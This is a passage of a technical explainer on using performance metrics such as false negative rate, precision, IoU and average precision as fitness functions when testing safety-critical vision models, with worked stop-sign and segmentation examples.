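# Choosing a performance metric as the fitness function when testing safety-critical vision models

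## What a fitness function does when a vision model is tested

A fitness function scores a test input, or a whole test set, by how well it exposes failures of the system under test. Computer vision models are neural networks that, for example, recognise road signs, find pedestrians or trace railway tracks in camera images. When engineers test them, the score is often a standard performance metric, such as the share of real objects that the model misses. The metric used to measure the model's performance then also determines which images count as good tests, so an engineer who picks one that ignores missed objects may collect images that expose some other weakness.

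No test can cover every image that a vision model may meet. The number of possible greyscale images of only 32 by 32 pixels, with 256 brightness levels, has 2,467 digits. Nearly all of them are noise, but the ones that a car's camera could record are still far too many to collect, let alone label. Describing scenes by their conditions instead of their pixels still leaves too many to test. Hauer, Pretschner and Holzmüller (2019), in *Fitness Functions for Testing Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems*, describe one highway manoeuvre, a lane change among three other cars, with ten parameters such as starting positions and target speeds. Testing ten values of each parameter in every combination would take ten billion simulated drives, and because the parameters are continuous, the number of possible drives is infinite. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical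 ML Components*, likewise start from the problem that a dataset covering all potential real-world situations would grow exponentially and be impossible to collect.

Engineers narrow the task with an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions they design the system for, such as road types, weather and light. For a stop-sign recogniser, Sahu and Carlan set a basic ODD of all weather conditions, lighting and sign sizes, adding that a real one would also include the age and condition of the sign. The ODD removes images the system doesn't need to handle. The remaining set is still too large, and much of it is uninformative. In the highway example, most parameter settings yield no useful test, because the car under test never changes lane or the other cars are in the wrong place when it does.

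Testers therefore look for good test cases rather than many. Hauer and colleagues call a driving scenario good if a correct system comes close to the limits of safe operation in it and a faulty system exceeds them. *Fitness Function Templates for Testing Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems* (Kolb, Hauer and Pretschner, 2021), which Sahu and Carlan cite for fitness functions, extends the approach from highways to intersections. Formally, a fitness function is a mapping f: A → W from the space of test cases A to a set of values W. The values must be totally ordered, so that the better of any two test cases gets the better value. A search algorithm uses only these values to compare test cases. Hauer and colleagues note that it performs like random selection if all unsuccessful candidates get the same constant value.

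A fitness function differs from the loss function that guides a model's training. *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning* (Terven, Cordova-Esparza and colleagues, 2023) explains that training adjusts the model's parameters to minimise the loss, and a performance metric evaluates the model afterwards. In a test with a fitness function, the model stays fixed and the images change.

### Scoring one image and scoring a set

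A fitness function that scores single images is used to steer a search. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) defines search-based testing by four parts: the system under test, a domain of possible inputs, one or more fitness functions, and an oracle, which turns fitness values into a pass or a fail. In its example of a lane-keeping system, the fitness is the car's largest distance from the centre line during a drive, and the oracle declares a failure when that distance exceeds a threshold. Two passing drives can therefore have different fitness, and the one that came closer to the edge of the lane is the better starting point for the next attempt.

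The search algorithm creates a first batch of candidates, a simulator turns them into test inputs, the model processes them, and the fitness function scores the outcome. The algorithm then varies the more promising candidates and repeats the cycle until the budget runs out. *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (2026) presents this as the alternative to enumerating the complete input space, but cautions that its success depends strongly on the fitness functions and on how the inputs are represented. Attaoui and Pastore (2025), in *GAN-enhanced Simulation-driven DNN Testing in Absence of Ground Truth*, describe such a search for a model that labels the terrain in images of Mars. The fitness function scores each generated landscape by how well the model's labels overlap with the correct ones, and the search minimizes that score.

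A fitness function can also score a whole set of images to help determine whether the set adds anything to the existing tests. For example, Sahu and Carlan measure a performance metric on newly gathered data and treat the data as effective if the model does worse on them than on the original test set.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*, express test selection as a formula. Let f(M, X, Y) be the accuracy of model M on images X with correct answers Y, and suppose the budget covers labelling 500 images. A tester who wants to detect faults looks for the 500 images on which f is lowest. A tester who wants to estimate the model's performance looks for 500 images on which f is closest to its value on the full pool. If the model gets 9,400 of 10,000 images right, the ideal set for detecting faults would contain 500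 of the 600 failures and have an accuracy of zero, while the ideal set for estimation would have an accuracy of 94%. Accuracy on images chosen for their difficulty therefore does not estimate how the model will perform in operation.

Nobody can find the lowest f directly, because the images in the pool have no labels yet. Zhang and colleagues compare 15 ways of choosing unlabelled images, for instance by the model's uncertainty or the images' diversity, in 1,640 experimental scenarios. Methods that favour diversity estimated performance better than methods designed for that purpose. The study counts faults as well as wrong predictions. Several wrong predictions can share one cause, so they group the failures into clusters of similar inputs and count each cluster as one fault.

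Test adequacy is the degree to which a test set is good enough, by a stated criterion, for testers to rely on its results. Kao, Burnham and colleagues (2026) argue in *ADEPT* for assessing the test set itself, because good performance on it does not guarantee good performance on new images. Their software includes several families of criteria. Neuron coverage measures how much of the network's internal activity the test images trigger. Surprise adequacy measures how far those images depart from the training data, judged by the network's activations. Other criteria measure the variety of image features in the set, or how well the images cover the borders between the model's classes. To compute a mutation score, testers inject faults into copies of the model and measure the share of copies that behave differently from the original on the test set.

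Coverage criteria can disagree with a performance-based fitness function. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) gives the example of a test set made up only of edge cases, which may reveal many faults and still have low coverage. Sahu and Carlan similarly distinguish a good test set, which uncovers defects, from an adequate one, which uncovers defects of every safety-critical class that the engineers have identified. Poor model performance on a test set is evidence that the set is good in this sense, but it cannot show that the set is adequate, because the failures may all be of one kind.

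### Counting errors in three vision tasks

Every performance metric in this family compares the model's output with the ground truth, the correct answer for each image. People usually produce the ground truth by hand, which takes time and often expertise. A simulator can produce it automatically, but only if its makers built in that feature. Attaoui and Pastore point out that PANGU, a simulator that space companies use to render planets and asteroids, produces no segmentation labels, and they used a custom-built Mars simulator instead.

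The form of the ground truth depends on the task. *Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2022), a guide to choosing metrics for biomedical images, treats the common vision tasks as classification of images, objects or pixels. In image classification, the model assigns one class to the whole image, so the ground truth is a single label. In object detection, the model draws a box around each object and gives it a class and a confidence score, and the ground truth is a list of boxes with their classes. In semantic segmentation, the model assigns a class to every pixel, so the ground truth is a map the same size as the image. *Metrics Reloaded* warns that researchers often frame a detection problem as segmentation and then use metrics that ignore whether the model located every object.

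A yes-or-no decision at any of these levels has four possible outcomes. A true positive (TP) is an object correctly found, a false negative (FN) is a missed object, a false positive (FP) is a false alarm, and a true negative (TN) is an absence correctly reported. The engineers choose which class counts as positive. *Applying Deep Neural Networks to automate visual verification of manual bracket installations* (Oyekan, Quantrill and colleagues, 2024) studies the inspection of brackets inside aircraft wings and uses incorrectly installed brackets as the positive class, so a false negative is an incorrectly installed bracket that passes inspection.

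For a class label the comparison with the ground truth is immediate. Boxes need an extra step, because a predicted box almost never coincides exactly with the real one. The usual measure of agreement is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the two boxes share divided by the area that either covers. It runs from 0 for boxes that do not touch to 1 for identical boxes. A detection counts only if its IoU with a real object passes a threshold, typically 0.5 according to *What's in the Black Box?* (2022). The matching, as *Efficient Graph-Friendly COCO Metric Computation for Train-Time Model Evaluation* (2022) sets it out, goes as follows:

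1. Take a predicted box and compute its IoU with the real boxes of the same class.
2. If at least one IoU exceeds the threshold, match the predicted box to the real box with the highest value and count a true positive.
3. Go on until no predicted boxes or no real boxes remain.
4. Count each leftover predicted box as a false positive.

Each real object without a match is a false negative. A second box on a sign that already has a match is a false positive, even if it fits well.

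Suppose a real stop sign has a box of 100 by 100 pixels, and a detector predicts a box of the same size 20 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so the IoU is 0.67 and the prediction counts as a true positive. If the predicted box is 40 pixels too far to the right, the shared area is 6,000 pixels and the union is 14,000, so the IoU falls to 0.43. This counts as two errors, a false positive for the misplaced box and a false negative for the unmatched sign. With a lower threshold of 0.4, there would be no errors, so anyone who reports a detector's false negatives also has to report the threshold.

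Object detection also has no definite count of true negatives, because an image contains endless places where a detector could draw a box and correctly does not.

### The five candidate metrics

Sahu and Carlan write that a fitness function for machine learning may measure "accuracy, false negative rate (FNR), mean Intersection over Union (mIoU), precision, or recall". They consider choosing metrics, for both performance and data quality, "out of the scope of this work", and observe that developers in practice use the metrics for which they have tools or experience. Their list omits average precision, the area under the precision-recall curve, which is the usual summary metric for object detectors.

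A stop-sign model illustrates the four metrics based on simple counts. The model decides whether each of 10,000 images shows a stop sign. This is image classification, so true negatives exist. The set has 200 images with a sign and 9,800 without.

| | Model reports a sign | Model reports no sign |
|---|---|---|
| **Image has a sign** | TP = 160 | FN = 40 |
| **Image has no sign** | FP = 20 | TN = 9,780 |

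The formulas give these values:

| Metric | Formula | Stop-sign example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + TN + FN) | 9,940 / 10,000 = 99.4% |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 160 / 200 = 80% |
| False negative rate | FN / (TP + FN) | 40 / 200 = 20% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 160 / 180 = 88.9% |
| Mean IoU | (1/C) × Σ TP_c / (TP_c + FP_c + FN_c), summed over the C classes | needs pixel labels |

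Recall and FNR divide by the number of real signs, precision by the number of alarms, and accuracy by the total number of decisions. When the fitness function has to score one image at a time, recall and FNR are undefined for any image without a stop sign, because TP + FN is zero. If the image has exactly one sign, recall can only be 0 or 1.

Mean IoU applies the overlap measure to segmentation by averaging the IoU of each class. The IoU for class c is TP_c / (TP_c + FP_c + FN_c), where TP_c is the number of pixels the model correctly assigns to the class, FP_c the number it wrongly assigns to it, and FN_c the number it wrongly leaves out. If an image of 10,000 pixels contains 1,000 pixels of railway track, and the model marks 900 pixels as track, 800 of them correctly, the IoU for track is 800 / (800 + 100 + 200), or 72.7%. For the background it is 8,900 / (8,900 + 200 + 100), or 96.7%,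 so the mean IoU is 84.7%. A single image can have almost any value between 0 and 1 on this metric, so a search can distinguish between images more finely than if it recorded only whether the model found or missed one sign.

### The direction of the score

A better test is one on which the model does worse, so a search for failing images maximises FNR and minimises accuracy, recall or mean IoU. Suppose fog makes the model miss 80 of the 200 signs in the 10,000 images instead of 40, while false alarms stay at 20. FNR rises from 20% to 40%, recall falls from 80% to 60%, and accuracy falls from 99.4% to 99.0%. In a segmentation task, mean IoU would also fall if the fog led to more wrongly labelled pixels.

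Precision is a less dependable sign of difficulty, and a search that minimises it looks for false alarms. In the fog example, precision falls from 88.9% to 85.7%. But if the fog also cut false alarms from 20 to 5, precision would rise to 96%, even though the model would still miss twice as many signs as before.

Mistakes about direction are easy to make because many search procedures only minimise. Hauer and colleagues use such a procedure and put a minus sign in front of any quantity they want to maximise. FNR needs the same treatment, or the search will find the images that the model handles best. One search can also combine both directions. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026), which concerns models that describe the inside of a car or answer questions about it, minimises the quality of the model's responses and maximises the diversity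 of the scenes. Everyday wording can also confuse the direction. Sahu and Carlan write that the FNR of their stop-sign model "dropped" to 32.6% under simulated snow, when the FNR had risen from 3.33% and performance had dropped.

FNR and recall always add up to 1, so they carry the same information. A search that maximises FNR ranks any collection of images exactly as one that minimises recall does, and a requirement to miss at most 5% of signs is the same as a requirement to find at least 95%. The same change can still look larger in one metric than in the other. In the fog example, the 40 additional missed signs double FNR but reduce recall by a quarter. The list of five therefore contains four distinct measures, and a search that already uses FNR gains nothing from adding recall as a second objective.

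## What accuracy, false negative rate, recall and precision reward and hide

The stop-sign model misses 40 of the 200 signs in its test set of 10,000 images and raises 20 false alarms. Suppose the engineers collect two more batches of 100 images each. Batch A shows stop signs in snow, and the model misses 50 of them. Batch B shows streets without a stop sign, many with red advertisements, and the model reports a stop sign in 50 of them. Both batches are hard tests, because the model gets half of each wrong, compared with 0.6% of the original images. The table gives the scores after the engineers add either batch to the original set.

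| | Original set | With batch A | With batch B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TP | 160 | 210 | 160 |
| FN | 40 | 90 | 40 |
| FP | 20 | 20 | 70 |
| TN | 9,780 | 9,780 | 9,830 |
| **Accuracy** | 99.4% | 98.9% | 98.9% |
| **Recall** | 80% | 70% | 80% |
| **FNR** | 20% | 30% | 20% |
| **Precision** | 88.9% | 91.3% | 69.6% |

An engineer who uses accuracy as the fitness function would rate the two batches as equally good tests. With FNR, batch A looks effective and batch B looks worthless. With precision, batch B looks effective, and batch A looks easier than the original set.

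Many researchers choose a metric out of habit. In *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation*, Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues (2024) examined 138 biomedical image analysis competitions from 2018 to 2022 and found that 24% based their choice of metrics on common practice in the field. The paper, the companion to *Metrics Reloaded*, catalogues the ways metrics mislead. Its 2023 preprint lists 37 sources of such problems, compiled by 62 experts over several rounds of surveys. Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues expect these problems to carry over from medicine to other kinds of images, and several apply to the two batches of stop-sign images.

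### Accuracy and the weight of easy images

Accuracy counts all wrong decisions equally. Each batch adds 100 decisions, 50 of them wrong, so either one lowers accuracy to 9,990 / 10,100. Vonderhaar, Elvira and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Training Datasets for Machine Learning with Ontologies*, raise this objection to relying on accuracy in safety-critical systems such as self-driving cars. They add that a model can reach high accuracy by always choosing the more common class. A model that never reports a stop sign would get 9,800 of the original 10,000 images right, an accuracy of 98%, only 1.4 points below the real model.

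The fall in accuracy is also small, about half a point for a batch on which the model fails half the time, because the 9,780 true negatives in the original set dilute it. If the engineers had another 90,000 images of empty road and the model classified them all correctly, accuracy would start at 99.94% and batch A would lower it to 99.89%. FNR would still rise from 20% to 30%. If the team accepted new data as effective only when accuracy dropped by at least 0.3 points, whether the same batch passed would depend on how many images of empty road were in the original set. Pixel accuracy in segmentation has the same weakness when most of the image is background.

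Scoring each batch by itself removes the dilution, but the model's accuracy is 50% on both, so the engineers still can't tell them apart. Every image in batch A contains a sign, so there are no true negatives or false positives, and accuracy equals recall. A team that classifies images and tests only on images with the object can therefore use either metric.

Balanced accuracy is a common replacement. It is the mean of recall and specificity, where specificity is TN / (TN + FP), the share of sign-free images on which the model correctly reports nothing. It starts at 89.9% and falls to 84.9% with batch A, but batch B only brings it down to 89.6%, because 50 more false alarms are few among 9,900 images without a sign. Reinke and colleagues show a similar case, in which accuracy and balanced accuracy both stay high despite many false positives. In their example the problem becomes visible in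 the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely the model's decisions correlate with the ground truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) runs from −1 to 1. For the stop-sign model, it falls from 0.84 to 0.79 with batch A and to 0.74 with batch B. MCC thus responds to both kinds of failure, but an engineer can't tell from the lower value alone which kind caused it.

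### False negative rate and recall ignore false alarms

Only images with a stop sign affect FNR. Batch B contains none, so FNR would stay at 20% even if the model raised a false alarm on all 100 images. A search that maximises FNR does not select for images that cause false alarms, so the engineers will not learn from it that red advertisements confuse the model.

In the extreme case, the model reports a stop sign in every image. Its FNR is 0% and its recall 100%, the best possible values, although only 200 of its 10,000 reports are correct. Vonderhaar and colleagues likewise note that a model that always predicts the rare class has high recall without having learned to distinguish the classes. No test image could raise this model's FNR above zero, so a search guided by FNR would find no failures.

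A milder version can occur during normal development. If the engineers respond to batch A by making the model report signs more readily and then repeat the test, FNR falls, and by that measure they have fixed the fault. They need a metric that includes false positives to find out whether the model now also brakes for advertisements.

FNR is easier to compare across datasets than accuracy or precision because it doesn't depend on prevalence, the share of images that contain the object. If the model misses one sign in five, its FNR is 20% whether signs appear in 2% of the images or in half of them. Reinke and colleagues list poor comparability across datasets as a problem for accuracy and precision, but not for recall.

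Images without a stop sign contribute nothing to an estimate of false negative rate (FNR), which is a disadvantage when signs are rare. If 2% of the images from a test drive show a stop sign, a random sample of 500 has about ten signs, so engineers may pay for 500 labels and get only about ten useful observations. A single additional miss then raises FNR by about ten percentage points.

### Precision depends on how common the object is

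Precision rises with batch A because the snow makes the model miss signs but causes no false detections. All 50 of the model's detections in the batch are correct, so its precision on the batch alone is 100%. Adding any batch with a higher precision than the existing set raises the combined precision, no matter how many signs the model misses in it. If the model found only one of the 100 snowy signs, precision would still rise, from 88.9% to 89.0%, while FNR would reach 46.3%.

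Precision also changes with prevalence. Let π be the share of images with a sign, R the recall, and F the false alarm rate, FP / (FP + TN), which is the share of sign-free images on which the model reports a sign. Then:

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

Precision depends on how common signs are in the test images, even when recall and the false alarm rate stay the same. The stop-sign model has a recall of 80% and a false alarm rate of 20 / 9,800, or about 0.2%. At those rates, its precision is 88.9% if 2% of the images contain a sign, as in the original set, 99.7% if half do, and 28% if one in a thousand does. Reinke and colleagues illustrate the effect with an algorithm that has a recall of 90% and a specificity of 80%. By the formula, its precision is 82% when half of the images are positive and 98% when nine in ten are.

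A search can therefore easily lower precision without finding a harder image, by picking fewer images with signs. A tester who wants to use precision has to keep the proportion of images with signs constant across test sets. Alternatively, the tester can use the false alarm rate, which does not depend on that proportion. Batch B raises the false alarm rate from 0.20% to 0.71%, and batch A leaves it unchanged.

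FNR and the false alarm rate together distinguish the two batches, since each batch changes only one of them. Maier-Hein and colleagues generally recommend several complementary metrics from different families, because a single metric typically can't cover everything that matters in an application. *Advancing standards in biomedical image analysis validation*, a later perspective on their framework, calls the advice against relying on a single metric highly generalisable. The metrics have to measure different things, and sensitivity and recall, for instance, are two names for one formula. Reinke and colleagues report that three of the 138 competitions had unknowingly used two versions of the same metric in their rankings.

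### Object detectors have no true negatives

The figures so far come from image classification. In object detection, a true negative would be a box that the model correctly did not draw. A 1,000 by 1,000 pixel image contains about 250 billion rectangles. If every empty one counted as a correct decision, a detector that missed the only stop sign in the image would have an accuracy of 99.9999999996%. Counting only rectangles of certain sizes or positions would change the figure, but any such rule would be arbitrary.

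Accuracy, specificity, balanced accuracy, the false alarm rate and MCC all need TN, so they have no natural form in object detection. FNR, recall and precision can be calculated without TN. *A Comparative Study of Modern Object Detectors for Robust Apple Detection* (2026) reports 1,465 true positives, 920 false positives and 46 false negatives for one detector on orchard images, and lists true negatives as undefined. The FNR is therefore 46 / 1,511, or 3.0%, and the precision is 1,465 / 2,385, or 61.4%. A tester who looked only at FNR would consider the detector nearly faultless and overlook the 920 false positives.

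Some detector metrics do have "accuracy" in their name. In *EPSM*, Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025) describe Multiple-Object-Detection Accuracy, which is 1 minus the ratio of errors (misses plus false positives) to real objects. For the apple detector, this is 1 − 966 / 1,511, or 0.36. The metric leaves out true negatives, so they can't dilute the errors, but it still adds misses and false positives together. A detector with 920 misses and 46 false positives would have the same score.

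Another way to recover true negatives is to turn detection back into classification by asking only whether the detector reported at least one sign in the image. Reinke and colleagues warn that this discards the location and number of objects. An image with three signs counts as a success if the detector finds one of them. An image with one sign also counts as a success if the detector's only box is on a tree and the sign is elsewhere in the image.

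The simplest substitute for measuring false alarms in object detection is the number of false positives per image. In the stop-sign example, it rises from 0.002 to about 0.007 with batch B and barely changes with batch A. Like accuracy, it improves when the test set includes many easy images, so a new batch needs its own score.

### Thresholds change the score without changing the model

The test software discards a detector's boxes that fall below a confidence threshold, then matches the remaining boxes to the real objects. This threshold and the IoU threshold for matching both affect how many objects count as missed.

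Take a small test set with five stop signs, on which a detector produces six boxes:

| Box | Confidence | Content | IoU with the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | First sign | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.90 | Second sign | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.80 | Advertisement | – |
| 4 | 0.70 | Third sign | 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.45 | Fourth sign | 0.57 |
| 6 | 0.30 | Tail light | – |

The detector draws no box for the fifth sign. Its FNR depends on the thresholds as follows:

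| Confidence threshold | FNR with IoU threshold 0.5 | FNR with IoU threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 20% | 60% |
| 0.50 | 40% | 60% |
| 0.85 | 60% | 80% |

The FNR ranges from 20% to 80% for the same model and images. Gamerdinger and colleagues note that IoU thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7 are both common in practice. If one team tests on clear images with a threshold of 0.5 and another tests on snowy images with 0.7, they can learn little about the effect of snow by comparing their results.

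Very low and very high IoU thresholds both cause problems. Reinke and colleagues point out that if any overlap counts as a detection, a detector can succeed by predicting very large boxes. A box around the entire image would count as having found the sign. A strict threshold is unreliable for narrow diagonal objects, whose boxes consist mostly of background. In one of their examples, two predictions differ by a single pixel in one dimension, yet one counts as a true positive and the other as a false positive. A search that maximises FNR may collect such borderline images even though the detector has located the object well.

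Lowering the confidence threshold can only add boxes, so the detector will find at least as many signs but may also raise more false alarms. The apple study counted all boxes with a confidence of at least 0.05, a very low threshold that favours a low FNR over high precision.

Engineers should use the confidence threshold that the system will use in operation, and fix it before they compare tests. *RipBench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting rip currents, also fixes thresholds before testing. For each model, it tries several thresholds on a validation set and keeps the one with the best F2 score, which combines precision and recall but gives recall more weight. It then applies that threshold unchanged to the test set.

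Choosing a new threshold for each test set can hide the effect the engineers are looking for. Suppose snow halves every confidence score in the example. The highest score is then 0.475, so at a threshold of 0.5 the detector reports nothing and FNR rises from 40% to 100%. If the engineers lowered the threshold to 0.25 for the snowy images, FNR would return to 40% and the snow would appear harmless, even though a car with a fixed threshold of 0.5 would miss every sign.

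### Average precision and its mean over classes

Average precision (AP) avoids the choice of a single confidence threshold by combining all of them. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) explains the calculation. The software ranks the boxes from the most to the least confident, leaving out those below some minimum, and computes precision and recall after each one. This gives precision as a function of recall, p(r), and AP is the area under the curve:

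AP = ∫₀¹ p(r) dr

At an IoU threshold of 0.5, the first two boxes in the example are correct, so recall is 40% and precision is 100%. The advertisement leaves recall at 40% and lowers precision to 67%. After the fourth box, recall is 60% and precision is 75%, and after the fifth, both are 80%. The tail light lowers precision back to 67%.

Most implementations smooth this zigzag by replacing the precision at each level of recall with the highest precision at that level or any higher one. The smoothed precision is 100% up to a recall of 40%, then 80% up to a recall of 80%, and zero beyond that because the detector never finds the fifth sign. AP is therefore 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.72, or 72%.

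Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of the AP values over all classes. The IoU threshold is a separate choice. mAP@50 sets it at 0.5, while mAP@50:95 averages over ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. For the single class in the example, mAP@50 is 72% and mAP@50:95 is 33%. The gap comes from boxes that overlap the sign but fit it loosely.

AP also depends on the method of smoothing. Gamerdinger and colleagues note that the Pascal VOC and KITTI benchmarks average the precision at eleven evenly spaced levels of recall, whereas Waymo uses every point on the curve. The eleven-point method gives an AP of 74.5% for the same six boxes. The handling of ties in confidence can also change AP. Reinke and colleagues found that the evaluation code of COCO, a large collection of everyday images, processes boxes with equal scores one at a time, whereas that of Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes,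 processes them together. If the advertisement and the third sign both had a confidence of 0.80, processing them together would give an AP of 72%, and processing them one at a time with the sign first would give 76%.

In *Improving the Safety of 3D Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022) cite surveys that found more than ten variants of the mAP calculation. They warn that researchers could tune its parameters to get better scores, and they do not consider mAP a direct indicator of safety. Before using AP as a fitness function, a tester needs to settle on one implementation as well as one IoU threshold.

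AP is useful for comparing detectors whose final threshold hasn't been chosen. It has a serious drawback for testing a system with a known threshold, because it depends on the order of the confidence scores and not on their size. In the example where snow halves every score, the order of the boxes doesn't change, so AP stays at 72% (provided the minimum confidence is low enough to keep all the boxes). A fitness function based on AP would give the snowy images no extra value as tests, even though the fixed-threshold detector now misses all five signs instead of two.

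False alarms can also leave AP unchanged. A hundred more false boxes with confidence scores between 0.30 and 0.45 would all rank below the last correct box, so AP would remain 72%. But precision at a confidence threshold of 0.25 would drop from 67% to 4%. Reinke and colleagues list this insensitivity to low-confidence false positives as a limitation of AP.

When AP does fall, the drop alone doesn't show whether the detector missed signs or raised false alarms, and the same is true of accuracy. AP would be 55% if the detector also missed the fourth sign, and 53% if it found that sign but raised one more false alarm with a confidence of 0.99. With mAP, good results on other classes can also mask a bad one. If a model detects ten classes and the AP for stop signs falls by 20 points while the others stay constant, mAP falls by only two points.

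The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is a related metric for classification. The curve plots recall against the false alarm rate over all thresholds. Reinke and colleagues construct a dataset of nine images and three classes on which the AUROC is a perfect 1.0 for each class. A system that needs one threshold for all classes performs poorly on this dataset, because the best threshold for the first class produces many errors on the other two.

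In the comparison of apple detectors, the ranking depended on the metric. The detector with 920 false positives had the best results for strict localisation, but a different detector, with 745 false positives and 66 misses, had the best balance of precision and recall at the fixed threshold. Which of the two does worse on a new set of orchard images could also depend on the metric. AP can still serve as a secondary measure, alongside the FNR and the false positives at the threshold the system will use.

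### When a metric has no value

FNR and recall have no value on an image without a sign, and precision has none when the model reports nothing, because TP + FP is then zero. Both cases are common when a fitness function scores one image at a time:

| Image | Model's report | FNR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sign | Correct | 0% | 100% |
| One sign | Nothing | 100% | Undefined |
| No sign | Nothing | Undefined | Undefined |
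| No sign | False alarm | Undefined | 0% |

Batch B contains no signs, so its FNR is undefined when it is scored alone, though adding it to the original set leaves FNR at 20%. AP is also undefined on such a batch because it depends on recall.

Software may record an undefined result as "not a number", which can't be placed in the total order that a fitness function needs, so a search algorithm can't rank that image against others. Reinke and colleagues conclude that testers have to set their own rules for these cases according to the application. The rule can matter more than the model's performance.

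Leaving out images without a sign gives a mean per-image FNR of 40 / 200, or 20%, on the original set, the same as before. Another option is to give these images an FNR of zero, because the model missed nothing in them. The mean is then 40 / 10,000, or 0.4%, and the easy images dilute FNR just as they dilute accuracy.

Precision is undefined on 9,820 of the original images, which are the 9,780 true negatives and the 40 images on which the model missed a sign. Mean precision is 88.9% if these images are left out, 99.8% if their precision is set to 100%, and 1.6% if it is set to zero. Neither substitute works well in a search that minimises precision. Using 100% makes the search discard the 40 images with missed signs as perfect results, while using zero makes it count 9,780 correct decisions as failures, so it may return thousands of ordinary pictures of empty road.

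A tester can avoid most of this by adding up TP, FP and FN over a batch before dividing, and by including some signs in every batch. Precision can still be undefined if the model reports nothing in the whole batch. For a batch full of signs, that is the worst possible result, and the search should rank it as such. When the search has to score single images, the counts of misses and false alarms are always defined, and both are zero on an empty road that the model handles correctly. However, these counts favour crowded scenes, since an image with ten signs gives the model ten chances to miss one.

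## What intersection over union and mean IoU reward and hide

A semantic segmentation model classifies every pixel, so a missed person can be a tiny share of its decisions. For example, a street image might have 1,000,000 pixels, including 400,000 of road and 5,000 of a single pedestrian. If the model labels the whole pedestrian as road and gets everything else right, its pixel accuracy, the share of pixels with the correct class, is 995,000 / 1,000,000, or 99.5%.

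The IoU for the pedestrian class is 0, because the model found none of its pixels. The IoU for road is 400,000 / 405,000, or 98.8%, because the model labelled the pedestrian's pixels as road. Every other class scores 100%. If the image contains 19 classes, as many as the street-scene dataset Cityscapes uses for segmentation, the mean IoU (mIoU) is (17 + 0.988 + 0) / 19, or 94.7%. If it contains five, the mIoU is (3 + 0.988 + 0) / 5, or 79.8%. Mean IoU therefore shows the miss more clearly than pixel accuracy does, but still dilutes it, and does so more when the image contains more classes. A search that minimises mIoU would favour the image with five classes, although the model made the same mistake in both.

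Now suppose that the model finds the whole pedestrian but also labels 10,000 pixels of the surrounding road as pedestrian.

| | Pedestrian missed | Pedestrian found, with 10,000 surplus pixels |
|---|---|---|
| **Pixel accuracy** | 99.5% | 99.0% |
| **Mean class accuracy, 5 classes** | 80.0% | 99.5% |
| **mIoU, 5 classes** | 79.8% | 86.2% |
| **mIoU, 19 classes** | 94.7% | 96.4% |
| **Pedestrian IoU** | 0% | 33.3% |

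Missing the pedestrian is the smaller error under pixel accuracy. Mean class accuracy is pixel-level recall, the share of a class's pixels that the model labels correctly, averaged over the classes. The surplus pixels barely affect it.

Wang, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Evaluation Metrics for Semantic Segmentation*, recount that researchers came to distrust pixel accuracy because common classes dominate it. PASCAL VOC, one of the earliest competitions with a segmentation leaderboard, used mean class accuracy in 2007. That metric ignores false positives and so encourages models to mark too much, and the organisers changed to mIoU in 2008. mIoU is a better general measure of segmentation quality, but it also penalises outlines that are too large, even when a tester mainly fears missed pedestrians. Such a tester should at least report the pedestrian IoU separately from the mean.

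### Missed pixels and surplus pixels

IoU combines precision and recall. Dividing its denominator by its numerator gives:

1 / IoU = (TP + FP + FN) / TP = 1 + FP/TP + FN/TP

Since 1 / precision is 1 + FP/TP, and 1 / recall is 1 + FN/TP, it follows that:

1 / IoU = 1 / precision + 1 / recall − 1

In the earlier railway example, precision is 88.9% and recall is 80%, so 1 / IoU = 1.125 + 1.25 − 1 = 1.375. This gives an IoU of 72.7%, as before.

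Swapping precision and recall in this formula doesn't change the result. Suppose the true region has 10,000 pixels. A prediction that covers 7,000 of them and nothing else has a precision of 100%, a recall of 70% and an IoU of 0.70. A prediction that covers all 10,000 and another 4,286 outside the region has a precision of 70%, a recall of 100% and the same IoU. If the region is a pedestrian, a car that steers by the first prediction, which misses 30% of the region, may treat part of the person as free road, while a car that steers by the second keeps too far away.

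IoU penalises each missed pixel slightly more than each surplus pixel. Leaving out 3,000 pixels lowers it to 0.70, while adding 3,000 lowers it to 0.77. This difference is much too small to reflect how much worse it is to miss part of a person.

IoU can never exceed recall, so if the IoU for one pedestrian is at least 0.9, the model has missed at most 10% of that pedestrian's pixels. A mean IoU of 0.9 over ten pedestrians doesn't guarantee this for each of them, because the model could segment nine perfectly and miss the tenth completely.

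The Dice score, a common alternative in medical imaging, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so for a single region it ranks predictions in the same order as IoU. Adding it to a fitness function that already uses IoU provides no new information about that region.

### Averaging over pixels, images or objects

The usual mIoU for a dataset adds up each class's true positives, false positives and false negatives over all images before computing that class's IoU. This gives every pixel of a class the same weight, so large objects count for more than small ones. In a street scene, the large objects are usually close to the camera.

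Consider four images with five pedestrians. The model either finds a pedestrian completely or misses all of it, and it marks no surplus pixels.

| Image | Pedestrians | Result | Pedestrian IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One of 90,000 pixels | Found | 100% |
| 2 | One of 90,000 and one of 5,000 | Small one missed | 94.7% |
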